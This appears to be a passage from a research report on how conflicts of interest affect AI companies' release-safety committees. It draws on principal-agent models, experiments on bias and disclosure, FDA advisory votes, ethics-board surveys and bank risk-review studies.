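One person can have both a launch to deliver and a safety judgement to make. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies employees with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. In the model, employees earn a fixed sum plus a rate for measured results. An hour of work takes the same effort on any task, so employees can earn more without working harder by moving time from unmeasured tasks to measured ones.

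Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing to drill the skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers in 1989 to improve her performance rating. They show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of some of the work. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the case for bonuses on any other task that competes with it for attention.

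Launches are easy to count, but a year later it is hard to tell a careful review that prevented a disaster from an unnecessary one. A product leader who earns a launch bonus and sits on the safety committee will therefore tend to focus on the launch, even if they also care about safety.

The company could pay a commercial leader who also reviews safety a fixed salary with no launch bonus, or it could separate the two jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer who can divide work freely should make one person responsible for each task, giving the easily measured tasks to one employee and the rest to another. The employee with the measurable tasks should get the stronger bonus. For an AI company, this would mean keeping launch targets out of the reviewers' pay and safety judgements out of the product chief's job.

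Separating the tasks may be harder than the model suggests. Reading drills and creative writing can be divided freely because different teachers can teach them at different hours. A company can take the final judgement away from the head of product, but not the many safety decisions that go into building a filter.

### Who really decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but a superior who knows little will usually approve the subordinate's proposal for fear of choosing something worse.

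Suppose a board understands a proposed release well enough to form its own view 30% of the time, and management does 90% of the time. The board makes its own choice in 30% of cases. In another 63% (0.7 × 0.9), only management is informed, and its proposal goes through. Management therefore has most of the real authority, even though the board has all the formal authority.

Overload and urgency give subordinates more real authority, because their superiors have less time to investigate. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who get involved only after the documents are finished usually have to approve the annual report. OpenAI's SSC is in a similar position if it first hears of a problem when the leadership briefs it. A head of product without a seat on the review committee could likewise have real authority over it, if the reviewers depend on the product team to understand the safeguards.

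However, approving in ignorance is sensible in this model only because the subordinate's favourite project never harms the superior, whereas a dangerous release can. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if some projects are harmful and the subordinate has evidence that the superior can verify, the superior can withhold approval until the subordinate rules the harmful projects out. An uninformed committee therefore keeps some power if it rejects releases by default.

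The model also gives a reason to let commercial leaders share in the decision, because subordinates may otherwise withhold facts that would help their superior investigate. A subordinate expects only a fraction of their best outcome if the superior becomes informed and chooses, but gets all of it if the superior stays ignorant and the subordinate is informed. A product manager who expects half of what they want from an informed committee, and has a 90% chance of getting everything from an ignorant one, will keep quiet. People who make the decision themselves have no such reason to withhold facts, because nobody can use them to overrule their choice.

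In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates investigate less when their superiors interfere more, because their work is less likely to affect the result. Safety reviewers can be in this position too. If a chief executive regularly overrules the committee, its later reports may be less thorough as well as less influential.

Some superiors let a project start but keep the power to stop it at a loss. They stop it only when the expected damage from continuing exceeds that loss. Announcing a launch date increases the loss, so a board with the power to halt a launch would tolerate more risk after the announcement than before it.

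### When independent reviewers fail

In *Financial Risk Management* (2009), Landier, Sraer and Thesmar ask why independent risk managers failed to restrain traders before the financial crisis. In their model, a trader proposes one of two investments and a risk manager approves or rejects it. Both investments have the same average value, but one has larger possible gains and losses. The trader prefers the riskier one because she shares in the gains but not the losses. The trader and the risk manager both see a signal of which investment is likely to succeed.

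The risk manager improves investment choices mostly without rejecting anything, because a trader who expects a rejection proposes the sounder investment in the first place. The number of rejections is therefore a bad measure of a reviewer's influence. A committee that never blocks a release may be powerless, or the product team may have learned what the committee will not accept.

An example using their equations shows how fragile this is. Suppose the signal is right 70% of the time and points to the safer investment. The risk manager earns the same from either investment if it succeeds, and approves the safer one 70% of the time and the risky one 30% of the time. If the trader follows the signal, she expects 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the bonus for the safer investment. If she ignores it, she expects 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the bonus for the risky one. She follows the signal unless the risky bonus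 is more than about 5.4 times the safe one. If every proposal passed automatically, she would ignore the signal once the risky bonus was more than about 2.3 times the safe one.

If the risk manager also earns twice as much when the risky investment succeeds, he approves it 60% of the time, and the limit falls from 5.4 to 2.7. Giving him a share of the gains removes most of the benefit of having a risk manager. An AI company's reviewers might share in the gains through bonuses or company stock.

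Making the risk manager's pay independent is not enough either. The trader's bonus for the risky choice can be so large that she proposes that choice anyway and hopes for approval. A wider gap between the possible gains and losses has the same effect, which is worrying for AI companies, where both are growing.

Favours can also weaken the review. With a risky bonus five times the safe one, the trader in the example would still follow the signal. But if she can offer the risk manager a future job on the trading floor, worth 0.6 of the safe bonus to him and costing her the same, he approves the risky investment 90% of the time. Her expected gain from it rises to 0.81, compared with 0.49 from following the signal. Landier and colleagues connect this with Société Générale, whose internal inquiry into the trader Jérôme Kerviel's losses mentioned collusion by an employee in a supporting department.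 A safety lead who hopes for a senior product job is open to the same kind of offer, even if nobody makes it explicitly.

They also propose that a bank charge more for the capital behind an investment when the signal is against it, which doesn't require changing the membership. In the model, a high enough charge always restores the right choice. An AI company could similarly charge a launch team's budget for extra monitoring whenever tests find a warning sign. However, this depends on a reliable signal, and banks don't always adjust what they charge. UBS passed its cheap funding on to its business units without adjusting the price for how they used it.

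### Where the models disagree

Crawford and Sobel's model predicts that a commercial member becomes less useful as their stake in the launch grows, because colleagues can believe less of what they say. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a stake in the outcome motivates people to search for evidence. The difference comes largely from whether anyone can check the evidence. If both models are right, commercial members should improve decisions when they bring logs and test records, and add little when they offer only their judgement. Laboratory experiments on bias and dissent can test parts of this prediction.

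The models also differ on how much a seat matters. In the voting example, the outcome changes only when commercial members become the majority, and only for risks between the two thresholds. Aghion and Tirole's model would predict a smaller change, because the best-informed people already have much of the control. These predictions could be tested by comparing records of a committee's decisions before and after its voting membership changed, if the same people supplied its information throughout.

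In Landier and colleagues' model, removing product leaders from the decision loses no information, because the trader and the risk manager see the same signal. In Aghion and Tirole's model, it could make product staff share less. If so, a company that separated product leadership from safety review would get fewer voluntary reports of failing safeguards, even as its reviewers became more willing to refuse a release. Bank data can show whether banks with stronger risk officers take less risk, but probably not what traders stopped telling those officers.

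The most practical disagreement is about launch bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom would give the product chief a stronger bonus once somebody else has the safety job. Landier and colleagues predict that a bonus that rises steeply with a risky launch's success will overwhelm even an independent reviewer. A company that separates the jobs, as Holmstrom and Milgrom advise, could still get the failure Landier and colleagues describe. Its safety committee would have no commercial members, but its product team would keep proposing launches the committee ought to refuse.

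## Experiments on judgement under a conflict of interest

In the voting example, the commercial and safety members disagree about a release although they all put the risk at 4%. Members of real committees may also disagree about the risk itself. Several experiments have tested whether people with opposite interests can agree on an estimate, even when accuracy earns them money.

### Taking a side

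*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments. In one, 112 people negotiated the sale of a company in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent advising each of them. All four read the same information. The agents first advised their principals openly on the price, then privately gave the experimenters a valuation, with instructions to be as impartial as they could. They earned an extra $3 if their valuation came within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of eight professors of accounting and finance.

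Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Both groups had the same information and the same reason to be accurate, so the gap most likely came from the side they were on. They knew their role had affected them, but not how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

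The experimenters also varied the agents' pay. Some agents received a fixed $9, some shared in their principal's gains, and some hoped the principal would reward them with future business. Pay made no significant difference to the agents' private valuations, and even those on the fixed fee favoured their own side. But the experiment had only 56 agents across six combinations of side and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. The result is better evidence that some bias remains when a bonus is removed than that bonuses are harmless.

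In another experiment, every agent received the fixed fee. Some never met their principals, while others sat beside them or chatted with them for a few minutes first. The gap was smaller but still large, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who never met their principals favoured them less, though the difference could have been due to chance. When the experimenters offered agents a bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors', 57% took it, but only 25% were that close.

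Moore and colleagues think that people who have argued for one side easily recall its arguments when they later try to be neutral. People may also adjust their beliefs to fit what they have said in public. Both would apply to a head of product who has spent months telling customers that a model is nearly ready. Asking them to forget the launch and judge fairly would probably do little, because they would think they were already doing so. That belief also makes their advice harder to correct. The expert in Sobel and Crawford's model knows the truth and slants the report, whereas the agents in the experiments no longer had an accurate figure to hide.

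The remaining experiment used professionals. In it, 139 auditors from a large accounting firm judged five difficult cases, though nine later withdrew their answers. Half read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%. The difference is modest, but the auditors had reasons to be careful. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

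Moore and colleagues conclude that eliminating partisan allegiances may be the only way to eliminate conflicts of interest. Their experiments don't establish this because they didn't test weaker remedies, such as having agents first write down the other side's best arguments. The earlier *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) used the term "moral seduction" for cases where a conflict gradually compromises professionals and they do not notice how far.

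### Who the reviewers answer to

Moore and colleagues suspect that accountability to the principal influenced their agents more than money did. They cite earlier research in which people who had to answer to someone with known preferences shifted their judgements towards those preferences. Auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favorable report than those who felt accountable to colleagues in their own firm.

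Requiring reviewers to justify their judgements can help or harm. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of the research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, found that it encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience also needs to be well informed, want accuracy, and ask about the reasoning more than the result. People who have already committed to a position tend to put their effort into defending it.

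OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reports to the company's leadership. If the chief executive has announced a spring launch, the reviewers know what leadership would like to hear. A director who asks how they chose the tests, without indicating a preferred answer, is closer to the kind of audience that helps reviewers judge well. But if the director first asks after the group has written its recommendation, the reviewers will probably defend it.

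### Declaring the conflict

A simpler remedy is to let the head of product take part and have them declare their interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), with 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read one adviser's suggestion, and earned money for an accurate estimate. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. The other advisers earned more when it was too high, and half of their estimators read a note in large type explaining this.

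The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by another $4, and the estimators, who had no way of knowing how much to subtract, did not correct for the increase. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers who expect distrust may exaggerate to make up for it, and that advisers may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

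The conflicted advisers, who were paid for accuracy in their private estimates, gave private estimates only slightly higher than those of the other advisers, and the difference was not significant. Most of them apparently knew that they were exaggerating, unlike the agents in the company sale. Valuing a company, like deciding on a release, involves building an argument rather than just guessing, as the advisers did with a jar of coins, which may be why the agents persuaded themselves.

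A flaw in the coin experiment is that nearly everyone undervalued the jars. Inflated advice therefore sometimes brought estimators closer to the true value, and a hidden conflict did not make them less accurate. When Cain and colleagues instead measured errors against the private estimates of advisers without a conflict, hidden conflicts increased the estimators' errors and disclosed conflicts increased them further.

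Robertson (2011) repeated the recipients' half of the experiment online, using the average advice from the original. By the same adjusted measure, errors averaged $4.85 with a hidden conflict and $6.49 with a disclosed one. The result confirms that people correct too little when the advice gets worse, but the experiment assumes that disclosure makes advice worse. Participants who estimated without advice missed the true value by $11.65 on average, so even badly biased advice was better than none. A release committee is in a stronger position than these participants if it has its own test results.

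Later findings differ on how advisers respond to disclosure. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure typically made the advice of financial and medical professionals less biased, probably because it reminded them to put clients first. Ordinary participants playing advisers had no such norm. Sah also repeated the main experiment of a 2011 study by Cain and colleagues, on house prices, and again found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosure. Disclosure had little or no effect on the people receiving the advice. The effect of a declaration on a product chief may depend on which norm it brings to mind, and in a company that celebrates launches, that norm might favour launching.

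In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that the experiments with encouraging results make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A head of product who sincerely believes that a filter works would not look like a liar, so colleagues would have less reason to discount that person's claims.

People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer 50% too high or 50% too low. Warning the students that the suggestion came from someone trying to mislead them made no significant difference. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets and found that people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards advisers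 whose descriptions suggested low quality. At that rate, a reviewer who puts a risk at 4% and then hears 1% from the product team would settle on about 3%. A committee can guard against this with little effort by having members write down their estimates before the product team speaks.

Discounting a colleague's advice can also be socially uncomfortable. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) studied people's worry that rejecting advice after an adviser discloses a conflict of interest will look like an accusation. Their four experiments concerned medical and financial advice, but the worry could easily be greater between colleagues who have to keep working together.

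Disclosure seems most useful when the adviser can still get rid of the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014) found in three experiments with real money that disclosure could deter advisers from accepting a conflict of interest. If a company published its reviewers' launch bonuses, some reviewers might turn them down. Researchers have paid less attention to other remedies, and a review of conflicts of interest in biomedical research by Graham and colleagues (2025) called for more evaluation of them.

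### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on such a policy comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. State rules required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

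Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, with most readings just below it. Independent engineers who measured the same plants found 59% of them over the limit. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was less than proper measurements would usually cost, so some auditors probably did not take them.

The treatment had four parts.

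1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
2. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work, whatever they found.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

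Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The treatment cut false reports by about 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants, where the regulator's penalties were harshest. Part of that average reduction is due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and the share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly.

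Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest firms. It also didn't come simply from making auditors richer, since a firm had the extra income whichever plant it was visiting. Higher pay may still have helped by giving auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off.

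Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had an effect. Reported pollution at the treated plants had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. However, this compares one year with the next, so anything else that changed at those plants at the same time could also have caused the jump. The evidence for repeat measurements is more tentative. Auditors in the ordinary system, who did not expect checks, reported more accurately when the engineers had recently visited one of their plants.

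Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part would be weak alone. A plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even if their readings were checked. An AI company would be copying only one part if it paid its safety staff from a central budget but let the product chief choose which of them reviewed each model.

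The company could copy most of the rest. Someone outside the product team could assign the evaluators, and a second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests. But the engineers in Gujarat were measuring something with a true value, and they typically repeated a reading within about two weeks. A second team can check a test score, but nobody can measure whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. Paying for accuracy would therefore work for the testers but much less well for the committee.

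The kind of bias also matters. Many auditors in Gujarat were inventing numbers, and could become accurate by taking the measurements. The agents in the company sale were already trying to be accurate, and the $3 bonus did not make them so.

### Real and appointed dissent

A company worried that its committee agrees too readily could appoint somebody to argue against each release. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared such a devil's advocate with a person who really disagreed. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes what appears to be their first experiment on this. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and learned that others in their group also favored a low amount. In some groups, one person argued for a high amount, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked them to. The experimenters scripted the same arguments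 for both cases.

When the participants then listed their thoughts, those who had heard a devil's advocate mainly thought of further support for their original view, while those who had heard real dissent considered other possibilities. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. They tried three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned role, one whose opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. Real dissent produced better results than all three.

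In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth suggests that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. She also says that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so a single challenger, even a mistaken one, can free others to think for themselves.

These experiments support protecting safety reviewers who object, and recording their objections when a chair settles the group's advice. They can also support inviting the head of product, who may be the only person on a committee of cautious safety staff who sincerely thinks that a delay is a mistake. But the head of product can make that case without a vote, and a committee already leaning towards release would gain more from a sincere sceptic. The experiments measured thoughts and solutions in short discussions, so they do not show whether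 dissenters keep speaking after losing several arguments, or after a manager has written their appraisal.

### Stakes, reputations and shares

Participants in most of these experiments stood to gain or lose a few dollars. A release committee has much stronger incentives towards both bias and accuracy, and some scholars have argued that the threat of lawsuits gives professionals enough reason to be accurate. Moore and colleagues doubt that the opposing incentives balance. The pressure towards bias is immediate, while punishment is distant and unlikely. A product chief hears from a disappointed customer this week, but an overlooked biological risk might cause harm years later or never.

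Committee members also deal with each other repeatedly, unlike the anonymous students with the jars. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) found little bias when advisers had a reputation to protect, though adding disclosure increased the bias. A head of product who exaggerates will lose credibility if the filter fails soon after launch. Reputation gives less protection against rare disasters, because an overconfident adviser can go many releases without being proved wrong.

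Expertise protects against bias only partly, at best. The auditors still favored the company that had hired them, and the professionals in Sah's research improved on average after disclosure, but not necessarily in every case. AI safety staff have a shorter professional tradition than doctors or auditors, and they have no licence that they could lose.

The largest difference may be pay in company shares, because it gives safety staff a commercial interest too. In the experiment with fixed fees, the buyers and sellers, who had a direct stake in the price, also gave private valuations and earned money for accuracy. Their average valuations were $7.4 million apart, compared with $5.2 million for their agents. A safety lead with a large shareholding is in some ways more like a seller than a seller's agent. Shareholders also have a reason for caution, because shares can lose value after a disaster,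 but they cannot lose more than their shares are worth, however many other people are harmed.

In both negotiation experiments, the two sides' biases nearly cancelled out. The midpoint between the buyers' agents' and sellers' agents' estimates was $13.7 million in one and $13.9 million in the other, close to the professors' $14 million. Theories of opposed advocates depend on a similar balance. If everyone on a release committee holds shares that will rise with a successful launch, they are more likely to err in the same direction, and averaging their estimates won't remove the bias.

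## Records of votes and loans in medicine and banking

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) posts transcripts of the meetings where outside experts advise it on drugs. The transcripts show how members voted and which financial ties to drug companies they declared, so researchers can compare the two across hundreds of real decisions. Banks also keep useful records, which show who approved each loan and whether the borrower repaid it.

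### Votes on drug panels

Most members of an FDA advisory committee are doctors and scientists with jobs elsewhere. The company seeking approval presents its evidence, and an industry representative sits on the committee without a vote. The other members vote on questions such as whether to recommend approval. The votes are not binding, but *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the FDA followed its advisers' recommendations in most cases between 2010 and 2021. When they disagreed, the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval.

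*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 drug committees between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voter declared a financial tie, most often a consulting arrangement or an investment. Where the votes allowed it, the researchers compared members with and without ties at the same meeting, who had heard the same evidence about the same drug.

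Members with a tie to any affected company were 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug. Ties to the sponsor made no detectable difference, but only 11 meetings had usable votes, so the study could easily have missed an effect. Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to vote for the drug, casting 36 favourable votes rather than the roughly 30 expected if they had voted like colleagues without ties. This is odd, since a member with money in a rival company has a reason to hope the drug fails. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any company may reflect a generally favourable attitude to industry. In testimony to the FDA, CSPI (2024), a consumer group that Lurie later joined, described the relationship between ties and votes as "small".

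The researchers also recounted the votes at 43 meetings, leaving out the members who had ties. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, became more favourable at 8, and stayed the same at 4. The overall result never changed. The 31 meetings are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because the recount included unanimous votes. If a committee backs a drug by 12 votes to 0, removing any three members cuts the margin to nine, whether or not they have ties.

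A few votes can still decide a close case. In 2005 a committee considered the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without ties. Without the members who had ties, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Lurie and colleagues mention this meeting because it was notorious, though it fell outside the period they studied. It therefore doesn't show how often such votes change the outcome.

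A larger study, Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. It separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors. The results are odds ratios. If 60% of members without ties vote for a drug, their odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.49 raises those odds to about 2.2, which means 69% vote for the drug. The table applies the same calculation to each result and adds ranges derived from the published p-values.

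| Member's tie | Odds ratio | Approximate 95% range | Favourable votes, if 60% without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 1.04–2.14 | 69% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.77–1.75 | 64% |
| Advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 1.6–15 | 88% |

Pham-Kanter concludes that members with exclusive ties tend to favour the sponsor and that members with mixed ties do not, possibly because approval helps one company they have ties to and hurts another. But the range for mixed ties includes 1.49, so these figures do not firmly establish a difference between the two groups. The evidence on advisory boards is more striking, although the size of that effect is very uncertain. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) adds that shareholders and paid speakers with ties only to the sponsor also tended to favour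 it.

Biases of this size would rarely change a committee's answer. Pham-Kanter, now publishing as Kanter, later put the overall effect of a tie to the sponsor at about 10 percentage points, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. A typical meeting in Lurie and colleagues' sample had about 13 voters. In Pham-Kanter's data, 13% of participants typically reported a conflict, which would be about two people at a meeting of that size. If those two are each 10 points more likely to vote yes, the drug gains a fifth of a vote on average.

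Neither study can fully separate the effect of a tie from the reasons for having one. A company may hire experts who already think well of its drugs, and they might have voted the same way without the money. Screening could instead make ties look less harmful than they are, because both studies measured ties that the FDA had allowed. FDA procedures at the time of the earlier study excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) explains that federal rules also prohibit members from taking part in meetings that could affect their financial interests. The declarations can also miss indirect ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA has paid less attention to members who belong to groups funded by drug companies.

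*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review, found mixed evidence on whether members' financial ties were associated with their votes. The association was clearer among members of the public who spoke at the meetings, where those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of supporting the drug. Sponsors flew some speakers to the meetings that Lurie and colleagues studied, so the difference may largely reflect whom companies recruited.

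Excluding people with ties can also deprive a committee of expertise. When one committee considered the heart risks of the diabetes drug muraglitazar, no cardiologist took part, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict. A report by the Searle Civil Justice Institute describes concern inside and outside the FDA that strict exclusion rules could make the agency's decisions worse. Lurie and colleagues were more optimistic, because 7 of the 16 committees they studied had kept the rate of declared ties at or below 20%.

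### Pressure on research ethics boards

Drug advisers work outside the company whose product they judge. An institutional review board (IRB) decides whether research on human subjects may go ahead, and its members often work for the hospital or university that wants to do the research. In that respect, IRB members are more like an AI company's safety staff than drug advisers are.

In 2014, Vogeli, Applebaum and colleagues surveyed institutional review board members at 115 US medical schools and teaching hospitals, repeating questions from a 2005 survey (*Industry Relationships Among Academic Institutional Review Board Members*, 2015).

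| Members who | 2005 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a relationship with industry | 37.2% | 32.1% |
| Said they always disclosed their relationships | 54.9% | 80.0% |
| Felt that another member had not properly disclosed one | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| Felt pressure from their institution or department to approve a study | 18.6% | 10.0% |

The fall in industry relationships could be due to chance, but the other changes were statistically significant. Although disclosure increased, the share of members who voted on studies in which they had a conflict stayed the same. Vogeli and colleagues also found that members presented some studies to the board with a bias against industry. A company that removes commercial influence from its committee could likewise be left with reviewers who are too suspicious of the product team.

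These results depend on what members noticed and were willing to report, and the surveys did not link those reports to the boards' decisions. Some members may have felt pressure and resisted it, and others may have given way without realising. The surveys also cannot show why pressure became less common. But the pressure came from members' own employers, so a rule against ties to outside companies would not have removed it.

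### Loans that needed a second approval

Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied about 76,000 mortgage applications at a major European bank between 2008 and 2011. The bank paid loan officers by the volume of loans they made. It paid risk managers a fixed salary and held them responsible if too many loans defaulted.

Loan officers entered each applicant's details into a computer system, which rated the application and compared the loan with the value of the home. They could approve safer applications on their own. Riskier ones went to a risk manager, who made the final decision based on the documents and on emails and calls with the loan officer, without speaking to the applicant. In one case, the risk manager refused a loan for an old house because the buyers had not budgeted for repairs it clearly needed. This resembles a release review in which product staff give evidence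 and someone else makes the decision.

The bank sent its riskier applications to risk managers, and borrowers defaulted within two years on 3.18% of the loans those managers approved, compared with 2.81% of the loans that officers could approve alone. To separate the effect of review from this difference in risk, Berg compared loans just on either side of the cut-off for review. For loans worth 90% to 100% of the home's value, officers could approve applicants with a rating of 5 alone, and 4.36% of those loans defaulted. Applicants with a rating of 6 were slightly riskier and needed a risk manager's approval, yet only 2.54% of their loans defaulted. After allowing for the trend across ratings, Berg estimated that review cut the odds of default at the cut-off by about two-thirds.

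The bank extended the review to more kinds of loan in May 2009, which provided a second test. The odds of default on those loans fell by almost 60% relative to loans the change did not affect. Most of the drop came around the month the rule changed, so a gradual economic recovery probably does not explain it. The version in *The Review of Financial Studies*, Berg (2015), also reports that review reduced defaults by more than half.

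Loan officers could sometimes avoid review by changing the figures they entered. The bank's system kept their original entries. When Berg used those entries to decide which loans should have gone to review, the estimated reduction in defaults fell from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points. A product team could likewise describe a new model as a minor update to avoid a fresh safety report.

Any bank can reduce defaults by refusing more loans, so it matters whether the refused loans were bad. The risk managers refused about one application in five. If this cut the default rate from 5% to 2.5% among the loans they approved, the refused loans would have defaulted about 15% of the time (0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 15% = 5%). Berg also gives 15%, or 7.5% a year. The bank expected to recover about 69% of the money when loans of this kind defaulted, so it would have lost roughly 2.3% a year on the refused loans,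 compared with a typical margin of about 1%. By this rough estimate, the refusals made the bank better off.

Berg attributes the improvement to the opposed incentives of the two jobs, as in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. The benefit was about the same whether or not the loan officer was experienced, which is evidence against the idea that risk managers were simply more experienced. But review combined a second reading of the application, by someone who earned nothing extra for approving it, with the power to refuse it. Berg did not compare these risk managers with second readers who shared the sales bonus, so we cannot tell from the study how much of the benefit came from separating review from sales.

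In a 2014 presentation, Berg compared risk managers to the devil's advocate in the Catholic Church's process for choosing saints. The devil's advocate knew no more than anyone else and candidates rarely failed, but having an opponent was enough to make others behave properly. Appointed devil's advocates were less useful in experiments by Nemeth and colleagues, but the bank's risk managers, unlike those in the experiments, could refuse a loan and took the blame for bad ones.

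### The rank and pay of risk officers

Berg studied individual loans at one bank. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, compared 72 large US bank holding companies using an index of the strength of their risk management. Four parts of the index concern the chief risk officer (CRO): whether the bank had one, whether the CRO was an executive officer, whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's. On the other two parts, a bank scored higher if an independent director on the board's risk committee had financial experience and if the committee met more often than average.

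Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans and better returns during the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measure as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days. All the banks had a chief risk officer (CRO) by 2008, so having one no longer distinguished one bank from another. In 2009, however, the CRO was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of them.

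A cautious bank might both avoid dangerous investments and promote its risk officer, in which case the officer's rank would reflect the bank's caution rather than cause it. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by using each year's index to predict the next year's risk and by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between banks. They also used statistical methods meant to separate the effect of the index from changes in a bank's appetite for risk. They conclude that such changes cannot explain the whole relationship, but acknowledge that the two explanations are very hard to tell apart.

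Some of their evidence supports the more sceptical explanation. Banks with high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade, and did not strengthen it more than other banks. This would make sense if some banks had a lasting preference for risk. Berg's evidence on causes is stronger because a cut-off determined which loans went to review, although it comes from only one bank.

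The index also doesn't show how much a risk officer's stake in profits matters. It counts high pay as a sign of standing but excludes the officer's shares and options. A bank with a strong risk officer will not necessarily take less risk. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* notes that some banks might take more because they feel more confident under the new oversight.

### The Basel principle

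The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes guidance for banks and their supervisors in many countries. Its *Corporate governance* (2026) advises that a chief risk officer (CRO) should not manage or have financial responsibility for business lines or functions that bring in revenue. The CRO also should not hold another senior post such as chief operating officer, although small banks may have to combine some roles. National authorities can apply this guidance as they see fit, unlike the laws that bar sales staff from some financial and medical reviews.

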